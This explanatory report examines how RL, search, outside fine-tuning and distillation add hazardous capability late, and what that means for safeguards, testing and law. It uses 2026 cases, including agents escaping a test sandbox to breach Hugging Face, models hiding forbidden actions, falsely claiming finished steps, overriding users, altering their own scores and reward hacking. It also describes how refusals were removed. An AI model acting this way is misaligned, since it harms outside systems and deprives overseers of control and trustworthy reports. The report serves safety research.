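Researchers have observed that RL can teach models to exploit loopholes. It is a plausible hypothesis that this also teaches them to hack, because both involve looking for a gap between what a system checks and what its maker meant it to check. If the hypothesis is right, a developer could remove every security task from RL and still give the model security practice through badly built coding tasks.

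The closest evidence on skill comes from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems whose automatic checkers had 26 kinds of loophole, then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the new ones. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at finding loopholes they could already find. There were a few exceptions, including one kind that both models found only after fine-tuning.

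Without being asked, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25% of the new loopholes, and Qwen 3 32B exploited under 5%. The experiment gives some support to the idea that practice with one kind of loophole helps with others, but the models practiced on worked examples. EleutherAI had first tried RL on Qwen models, which learned to use loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. A loophole in a coding exercise is also much simpler than a flaw in a browser.

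Other experiments concern willingness more than skill. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, describes a large model that researchers at Anthropic trained on 80 RL environments they knew to be flawed. In simulations, the model made unauthorised attacks to get a better score. Its starting checkpoint never did this, though it may have had the skill to. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an AISI experiment on Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models, in which RL consistently produced reward hacking but only sometimes produced broader misalignment.

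A developer could test the hypothesis by adapting the paired RL runs suggested earlier, using flawed environments in one run and repaired versions of the same tasks in the other. If the model trained in the flawed environments did better on security tests even when both models were willing to try, it had probably learned something about hacking from the loopholes. Anthropic already has a starting checkpoint and a model trained from it in flawed environments, so it would mainly need to train the second model in repaired ones.

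### Skills that a program can score

Automatic rewards are scarcer in laboratory biology than in programming, so more RL could improve a model's hacking skills quickly and its laboratory biology skills slowly, even if the developer didn't deliberately favor either.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, Carter Musheno argues that training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. But he points out that a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, while making a biological weapon requires materials and physical work.

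Slower growth in practical danger doesn't necessarily mean slower growth in the model's capability. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed multistage work. Together, these results suggest that models can improve a good deal at written biology without making people much better in the laboratory.

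Capability has grown quickly in subjects where scoring is easy. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. For software engineering, results from the evaluation group METR imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. There is no comparable estimate for biology, so these figures don't show that growth is uneven across subjects. The cyber estimate also depends on the token budget used in testing. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

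AISI found that the benefit of a larger token budget differs clearly between subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

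This result concerns models that have already finished training, so it doesn't show what RL taught them. But it does suggest that someone willing to pay for long runs would gain more in hacking than in subjects with poor feedback. A model may therefore become more dangerous in some fields than in others when people use it, even if RL improved all its skills equally.

The claim about training fits the evidence but is still an argument. A developer could test it by measuring cybersecurity and biology skill immediately before and after the same RL run. The result might not hold for long, because developers are finding ways to score more kinds of work, including the computational biology tasks described earlier. A language model can also grade written answers against a detailed marking scheme, though RL may then favor answers that get high grades over answers that are correct.

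### Searching for what the filter removed

Corpus filters and restrictions on RL tasks limit what a model learns in training, but a model with a search engine can look up much of what it didn't learn. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could already use an abstract when the researchers supplied one. Training on search tasks goes further by teaching a model to write its own queries, judge the results and decide when to keep looking.

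OpenAI tested how much this can help with hazardous biology before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a private copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, and gave it a web browser during RL and testing. They attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to removing the model's refusals.

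It is less clear that search restored what a filter had removed. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cuts, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been cut this way, after training both not to refuse. The two did about equally well on biology. Apparently the cuts had removed little ability for search to restore, perhaps because half of each dataset was still enough to learn from. Search might not easily make up for a filter that removes a subject more completely.

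Browser access helped much less with hacking. Even after RL, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. This fits the earlier distinction between knowledge and skill, since a model can look up a missing biology fact, but reading about a security problem gives it little practice at working through one.

Researchers have observed that search can raise scores on hazardous biology, but they haven't shown how much of a strict filter's benefit it would cancel. The provider of a hosted model can at least block particular sites or limit who may use the search tool, but anyone running an open-weight model can connect it to whatever sources they like.

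### Further training by outsiders

An outsider can also continue training a published model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested in detail how far this could go. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. For the training, they used OpenAI's own RL system, which is probably better than what most attackers would have.

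The researchers first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its score on a graduate-level science test. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| RL tasks | Public and in-house biology questions, with web search | 264 capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles with a hidden answer), with a terminal and web search |
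| Effect of the training | Large gains on many tests | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on one of four main tests, behind on the others | Level or behind on every test |
| Strongest and weakest results | Above the expert baseline on long written answers, below it on finding errors in laboratory protocols | Good on the easiest challenges; no success on five simulated networks without hints |

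SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four further biology tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

The comparison probably understates what other open-weight models can do, because OpenAI retrained only its own. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models might also have improved with the same retraining. Even without it, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most biology tests.

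OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if the model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, for instance by giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then released the model.

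The extra RL did little to improve cybersecurity performance because the model mostly failed for general reasons. It managed its time badly, had trouble with tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL on a broad range of tasks, so a few hundred security puzzles couldn't do much to correct these habits.

More attempts could partly make up for this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once. An attacker searching open-source code on private machines could make that many attempts, but on a live network, hundreds of failures would be much more likely to attract attention.

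The gain might be larger for a model whose developer left security tasks out of RL, a case OpenAI didn't test. Such a model could have good general habits but little practice at hacking, and a short period of specialised RL might close that gap.

The study may also underestimate the worst case. Its training sets were fairly small, and the cybersecurity set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers used simple tools and didn't divide the work among several agents. They also didn't continue pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out, which a well-funded attacker might try if the right papers were available.

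Later open-weight models do more than any of these limits to make the study's result less reassuring. The study found that further training couldn't make gpt-oss, a model from mid-2025, dangerous enough to cross OpenAI's threshold, but this doesn't show that such training is generally ineffective. If a newer model already manages its time, uses tools well and recovers from errors, an attacker doesn't have to overcome the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss.

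Hosted models improved quickly at this kind of work. In August 2025, neither o3 nor gpt-oss could complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, but Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in April 2026. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the general direction is clear. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that models with similar cybersecurity skills would soon be more broadly available. Logan Graham, who leads red-teaming for the project at Anthropic, warned that other providers could release open or unsecured models at the same level, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

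Wallace and colleagues expected something similar, and thought that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. They also pointed out that if each release is judged only by the risk it adds beyond existing models, a series of developers could reach a dangerous level of capability through small increases. A new open-weight model therefore needs its own worst-case study, with a limit on absolute capability as well as a comparison with existing models.

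### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. It can give the student skills the teacher acquired through long RL, without the student's developer having to build the tasks or run the RL. Developers usually train on the teacher's outputs during supervised fine-tuning, which for Olmo 3 took less than a fifth as many GPU-hours as RL.

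Researchers have observed this kind of transfer for ordinary reasoning, as in the small model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions. Exploits can transfer in the same way. In the ICML study, students began to use an exploit after imitating a teacher that had learned it.

In an OpenAI study, Wallace and colleagues tried to pass on hacking skill by fine-tuning gpt-oss on an internal o3 precursor's successful solutions to security challenges, but gpt-oss's scores didn't improve. Having gpt-oss reword the solutions first, in case the other model's style was the problem, also made no difference.

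The difference may come from how much the student still had to learn. The base model for DeepSeek's student had little training in long reasoning, so it learned a new way to work from R1's examples. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in reasoning and tool use, and the solutions came from relatively easy challenges. If this explanation is right, distillation adds most when a weak student learns from a much stronger teacher, and the failed experiment is weak evidence of what would happen with a teacher like Mythos 5.

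Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that training a model on harmless reasoning, including a stronger model's solutions in mathematics or code, can also weaken its refusals. They found that a small amount of safety data can restore them.

A developer can reduce the risk by filtering the teacher's outputs the same way as the rest of its training data. This should catch hazardous facts, but it would miss general habits that make a model better at hacking, such as checking results and trying another approach after a failure. Those habits appear in ordinary coding solutions, which the developer most wants the student to learn from. The teacher's provider can try to detect and block large-scale copying, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's classifiers. If the teacher is an open-weight model, its developer can't do this, so only the student's developer can check what the student learns.

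## How much time is left when capability is set late?

Extra RL, a later checkpoint or training on a stronger model's answers can all make a model more dangerous shortly before release. Whether its developer still has time to respond depends on the safeguard's lead time and the warning time. Lead time is how early work on a safeguard must begin for it to be ready when needed. Warning time is how long the developer has between first seeing a capability and needing protection from it.

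Controlling a model during mid-training or RL shortens the lead time, because the developer can decide later. But a capability that arrives later also shortens the warning time, and this affects every safeguard, including those that don't involve training the model. Suppose a safeguard has a lead time of L weeks, the developer gets W weeks of warning, and work starts only when someone sees the capability. The release then slips by

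delay = max(0, L − W)

To avoid the delay, the developer has to start before it has seen the capability, on a forecast that it will appear.

### A worked schedule

In a hypothetical schedule, pretraining takes 12 weeks, mid-training 3, RL 8 and final testing 4, so the model is released at the end of week 27. Four weeks into RL, at the end of week 19, a test shows that the model has a hazardous capability. The developer then has eight weeks until release, four of RL and four of testing. If the model needs a classifier safeguard that takes ten weeks to build, the developer must delay the release by two weeks unless it had started work by the end of week 17, two weeks before the test.

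If the same capability had appeared at the end of pretraining, the developer would have had 15 weeks of warning, and the classifier would have been ready five weeks early. If it had appeared on the last day of RL, the classifier would have been six weeks late.

The developer could also go back and change the training. The table shows how long each option would take if the developer chose it at the end of week 19 and had the new data or tasks ready immediately, which is optimistic.

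| Response at the end of week 19 | Training to repeat | Release, end of week | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the pretraining corpus | 19 weeks | 46 | 19 weeks |
| Change the mid-training mix | 7 weeks | 34 | 7 weeks |
| Change the RL tasks from the start of RL | 4 weeks | 31 | 4 weeks |
| Return to a checkpoint from two weeks earlier and change the tasks | 2 weeks | 29 | 2 weeks |
| Change the RL tasks from now on | None | 27 | None |
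| Keep the training and build the ten-week classifier | None | 29 | 2 weeks |

If a developer changes a training stage and reruns it, the delay equals the time since that stage began. When a capability comes from late training, the developer has less warning but also less training to repeat. A classifier takes ten weeks to build whether the capability appeared in week 12 or week 23, so late capability is a much bigger scheduling problem for safeguards outside the model than for changes to the RL tasks.

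This advantage exists only if the developer changes the tasks that produced the capability. If the model can learn the same skill from ordinary programming, as the Claude results suggest for hacking, the developer may spend four weeks repeating RL and end up with much the same problem. Changing only future tasks is even less certain to work, because the model keeps what it has already learned.

A developer can also combine these responses. Restarting RL would delay the release by four weeks, to the end of week 31. The classifier, if started at the same time, would take ten weeks and be ready two weeks before the release, so it would add no further delay.

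The warning starts when someone sees the capability, which may be well after the model gained it. Suppose the developer tests every four weeks and the capability emerges just after the test in week 19. The next test, at the end of week 23, leaves four weeks of warning, whereas weekly tests would have left seven.

Updates to an existing model leave even less time. OpenAI has noted that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If an update consists of three weeks of extra RL and one week of testing, the developer can have at most four weeks of warning about any new capability.

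### Releases and delays in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced versions of this problem in 2026, when their models became much better at hacking.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected partners only |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with new cybersecurity safeguards |
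| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both models after US export controls |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the controls; access to Fable 5 returns on 1 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that Claude models entered real computer systems during evaluations |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its Astra model may have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
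| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in RL and a hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large RL run |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI has scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic avoided the release deadline by not releasing the model to the public, which left more time to build a safeguard good enough for general use. It gave the model to a small number of partners six weeks after its own staff began using it. Its classifiers for this group monitored for misuse but didn't block anything, because the partners needed the model for legitimate security work.

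Anthropic had said it would test new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models first. It began with Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement. The safeguards blocked prohibited and high-risk requests from real users for nearly eight weeks before Fable 5 came out. A mistake during this trial would have done less harm because Opus 4.7 was much worse at hacking.

Fable 5 arrived 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. That is longer than the eight weeks in the example, but the 15 weeks span two models, and Fable 5 was the newer and stronger one. Anthropic got most of its warning from Mythos Preview and used that warning to prepare for Fable 5. I expect most successful forecasts to work this way, since a developer that has just seen one model cross a capability threshold needs little foresight to prepare for the next. The approach helps least with the first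 model that makes a large jump.

Anthropic's classifier update during the Fable 5 suspension took at most 18 days, the time the export controls were in force. The update targeted one known technique in a system that already worked, so it is a poor guide to how long a first classifier for a new hazard would take.

OpenAI had less warning. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluations over the previous few days had shown large gains. The company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's highest capability threshold. In cybersecurity, a model at this threshold can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

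OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to start strengthening the safeguards, which gained it more than three weeks. It did not confirm the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) until 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have left only two days before release.

Those four weeks were not enough to build every safeguard from scratch, but OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February, when it first released a model that it treated as High, the threshold below Critical. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It warned that the safeguards would cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately intended, and at first opened advanced security work to only a small group of testers. Anthropic had made a similar tradeoff with Fable 5's biology classifier.

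### A late finding about behaviour

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, the model did poorly on alignment tests. It deceived more often than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which is where overstepping does the most damage.

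A classifier that looks for malicious users does little about this, because the user may have asked for something harmless. Monitoring the model's own actions can help, and OpenAI already did this with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI still chose not to release the new model.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the report. We can't infer from that interval how long it took to repair GPT-6.1, since the newer model may have come from a different training run and OpenAI knew about the problem before the newspaper did. The outside testing of GPT-6.2 gives a more useful measurement. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the non-profit received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier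 OpenAI models had refused them.

OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in that test. SecureBio received new launch candidates on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November, so the repair took at most two weeks and perhaps only one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout. The developer could make this late fix to the model's willingness to comply because the fault was narrow, an outside tester found it early enough, and another safeguard blocked the requests in the meantime.

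### When protection is first needed

All these calculations treat release as the deadline. This is reasonable for preventing misuse by outside users, who can't reach the model before then. It is a bad assumption for preventing harm that the model itself might cause, because developers give models tools and difficult tasks long before release.

The clearest evidence comes from a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents running OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that another, which OpenAI had never released or publicly named, also played a key role and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. That model had no release date from which to count back to a deadline.

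OpenAI learned of the incident a week after it happened, according to Fortune. It then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a future target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

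Other developers soon reported incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, first disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake, and the models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Meta disclosed the same month that a model in development had hacked an outside system through another testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

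Some of these cases support an earlier deadline better than others. Mythos 5 was already available to vetted users when the institute reported its test, and better isolation might have prevented several of the incidents even if the deadline for safeguards had stayed the same. The OpenAI and Meta cases are stronger evidence, because in each one an unreleased model affected a real outside system before a classifier planned for launch day would have been in place.

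The deadline may be earlier than first internal use, since models can run code and use tools during RL itself. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would do harm during RL on ordinary coding problems. The prompts included background information, for example that developers might abandon the model if its recorded performance was poor, but did not tell the model to do anything harmful. Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful code, such as code that altered its recorded score, at least once in 74.4% of training runs. Three reasoning models did so in 3.3% to 27.5% of runs.

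The researchers wrote the prompts to tempt the model, and they counted any run with at least one harmful output. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RL. But the results show that a model can take harmful actions during training without being rewarded for them, so it is risky to wait until training ends to add monitoring.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both treat RL as needing safeguards while it runs. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires monitoring of all RL and evaluations that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. OpenAI had already committed to safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, whether or not it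 plans to release the model.

In the illustrative schedule, a monitor that must work from the first day of RL has to be ready by the end of week 15. The developer doesn't see the hazardous capability until the end of week 19, so the warning time is minus four weeks. If the monitor takes ten weeks to build, work has to begin in week 5, while the model is still in pretraining, so the developer has to rely on a forecast or on a monitor built for an earlier model.

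Now suppose that staff start using an early version six weeks before release, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview before its limited release. Staff use would then begin at the end of week 21, two weeks after the capability appears. By then, the developer might not need a full misuse classifier for its own staff, but it would need isolation, monitoring and protection against theft.

### The 24-hour review

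Anthropic tried to add a check at this point. Early in Mythos Preview's training, there were signs that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held the first usable version back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours. Earlier models had gone into internal use as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready.

During the 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from internal coding work, reviewed the model's recent behaviour in RL, and had security specialists test whether it would steal its own parameters. The results went to research leaders, who decided whether to allow wider use.

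The review found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. It found some problems, including the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps when it hadn't, but it missed the most concerning behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, the model published internal code against a user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation and it shut down similar evaluations that other people were running.

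Anthropic gives several reasons why its one-day review could miss serious problems. Its automated tests struggled to imitate very long working sessions, restricting access to a small group reduced the variety of tasks, and the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Many of the worst behaviours were also rare. Early versions took a forbidden action and tried to conceal it in under 0.001% of interactions. At that rate, reviewers would need to examine about 300,000 realistic interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A longer review would help only if it produced many more realistic interactions.

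*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that testing before deployment can't be the main means of control. It calls for more emphasis on gradual access, live monitoring and plans for handling incidents. The Mythos case supports this conclusion, since monitored use revealed what the review had missed. But this approach makes the early deadline matter more, because monitoring has to be working when gradual access begins, and it detects some harms only after they have happened.

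The review was still worth doing, because it could have stopped a model with an obvious problem. Anthropic plans to repeat the review and to rehearse the tests on an earlier checkpoint, so that staff don't use up the 24 hours fixing their tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a similar measure, an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

### Which safeguards gain time and which lose it

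Safeguards that work through late training gain the most time. In February, for example, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking during Mythos Preview's RL, returned to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the environments before continuing. The repair to GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that refusal training gains time as well.

Changes to RL tasks usually take longer than those three days. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. A developer that wants to remove hazardous tasks at short notice needs a reliable record of what its tasks teach. The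 month is probably a better guide than the three days to how much work this takes.

A developer can choose a filter on the mid-training mix later than a corpus filter, but in the example must still choose it 15 weeks before release. Late capability gives the developer no extra time to choose a corpus filter, but it doesn't reduce the warning time either, because a corpus filter never had any.

When capability is set late, a developer has less time to build classifier safeguards for a new hazard, though the loss is much smaller if it can adapt existing ones. Outside testers also have less time. SecureBio took 18 days from access to final report, which would fit into the four weeks of testing in the example. But if the developer resumed RL during those weeks and supplied a substantially different checkpoint, the testers would have to repeat much of their work.

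Short warning is the biggest problem for isolation, monitoring of the model's actions and security against theft, because developers need them before release and they take a long time to put in place. In early April, after Mythos Preview had been in internal use for more than a month, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Most teams met their targets by early summer, perhaps two or three months later. In the example, even two months would use up all eight weeks of warning before release and far exceed the two weeks before internal use.

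These real durations are hard to compare with the ten weeks assumed for a classifier. The 18 days for Fable 5 cover an update, and the 27 days for Astra run from a public warning to a release, with much of the safeguard already in place. Estimating the delay properly would require knowing when work on a new safeguard began, when it first passed its tests, and how much the developer reused from an earlier model. It would also help to know when the capability first appeared in a saved checkpoint, which a developer could find out afterwards by testing old ones.

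The answers would change when a developer should start work. If a new classifier takes six weeks, the developer in the example can wait for the test in week 19 and still release on time. If it takes 16 weeks, the work has to begin by the end of week 11, before pretraining has finished and eight weeks before anyone has seen the capability.

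## Do tests and rules catch capability added after pretraining?

A developer gets warning of a hazardous capability only if someone tests the right version of the model, because a capability can show up clearly in one version and hardly at all in another. The developer could test the base model, the model after mid-training, any of a series of RL checkpoints, a version with its refusals removed, or the release candidate (the checkpoint it plans to ship). A separate problem is that the main legal rules in Europe and California cover models based on their training compute.

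### What to test, and when

Testing the base model is the best way to find out whether a corpus filter worked, and it gives the result early enough to change later training. A low score is much weaker evidence about how skilled the model will be after RL. Qu cites experiments in which checkpoints that scored higher before RL sometimes produced weaker models after identical RL, while success over many attempts was a better predictor. Other work that Qu reviews found that models gained more from RL if they already tended to check their work, backtrack and set subgoals. Two base models with the same score can therefore differ widely in capability after RL, so a developer should treat a base model's hazard score as a minimum estimate of the final model's hazardous capability.

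If a score jumps when the developer repeats the tests after mid-training, the cause is in a fairly small set of documents that the developer chose recently. These tests still can't measure skills that the model will only learn through practice during reinforcement learning.

During RL, the developer can run quick automated tests on every checkpoint and watch the trend. Expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model, can take weeks, and by then the model has changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran both on a version taken from an earlier snapshot. It chose that snapshot partly on automated scores, and used the same kind of scores to argue that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model in the areas that mattered. That was probably the best option available. But Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of Anthropic's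 most objective tests, and if two snapshots both score near the maximum on a test, the later one could still be more capable without the scores showing it.

Tests on a version without refusals don't measure how hard the refusals are to get past, so the developer has to test the safeguards separately. For an open-weight model, testing this version isn't enough, because outsiders can train the model further, as OpenAI itself did in its gpt-oss study.

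Tests of the release candidate most closely match what users will get, because they use the same tools, system prompt and classifiers. They may happen too late for the developer to prepare a new safeguard, as in the worked schedule, and their results go out of date if training continues. A model may also hold back during elicitation, and then even a well-timed test understates what it can do.

### How developers decide when to test again

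Anthropic tests most of these versions. For Mythos Preview, it ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and on a version without refusals, and reported the highest score on each test. Reporting the highest score is cautious, because noise inflates the highest of several scores. Anthropic based its final decision on the release candidates and on the trend during training.

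Anthropic used the same approach for Opus 5, but it may leave out expensive work such as uplift trials when a model doesn't advance the frontier and the results seem unlikely to change its conclusions. This is reasonable for a model that is weaker than an earlier one in every field, but riskier for a model that is weaker overall and stronger in one hazardous field, which specialised RL could easily produce.

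Anthropic used to have a numerical rule for when to repeat its full assessment. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, required a new assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a run with twice the operations and twice the efficiency would count as a fourfold rise. The six-month clause was meant to catch gains that don't come from a bigger pretraining run. But six months is a long time by the standards of 2026, when Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all appeared within a four-month period.

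The policy's third version, from February 2026, relies on judgement instead. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that each cover all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. This trigger applies to any gain, whether from pretraining, RL or better tools. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the duty depends on a release, so it doesn't by itself require a new assessment during a long RL run. Anthropic's description of the Mythos Preview assessment gives some reason to want a firmer rule. The company found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model, and its judgements of capability increasingly depend on opinion, such as reports from its own staff.

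OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in the same direction. The table compares early versions of the three companies' frameworks with later ones.

| Developer | Early trigger for new tests | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training gains (2024) | Release of a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report (2026) |
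| OpenAI | More than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023) | Any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Regular testing, with an alert level meant to give warning before the next round of tests (2025) |

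OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly covers some forms of capability added after pretraining, such as small updates that turn out to add a lot of capability and powerful agents that only OpenAI's own staff use. Google DeepMind's alert level includes a margin, so the test should raise an alarm if the model might cross the real threshold before its next test. The faster RL improves a model, the larger this margin has to be.

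A likely reason for dropping the numbers is that effective compute has become hard to calculate. Researchers usually estimate how much compute a better algorithm is worth from how much it lowers pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. RL can greatly change what a model does without lowering that loss.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He values pretraining loss as a research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on the RL stage.

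Kaplan's examples are OpenAI's own models. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. The near-equal losses fit Kourabi and Patel's claim that the two models share a base. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 relays two more scores from Kaplan's article in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026): 142.5 for o1, whose loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, and 137 for GPT-4.5. Because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

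The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, so the exact gaps depend on its choice of tests, but the order is hard to dispute. Kaplan has two further objections. A company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and it could respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He would keep loss as one measure and add the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

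### How the laws count later training

A law based on total training compute avoids the worst of this problem if it counts the compute used for RL. The European and Californian laws both do, though their wording differs.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act's explanatory recitals include in this total the computation used for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL isn't listed, but it clearly fits the description.

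California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations and is more explicit about what counts toward it. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), developers must add the compute from later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to that of the first training run.

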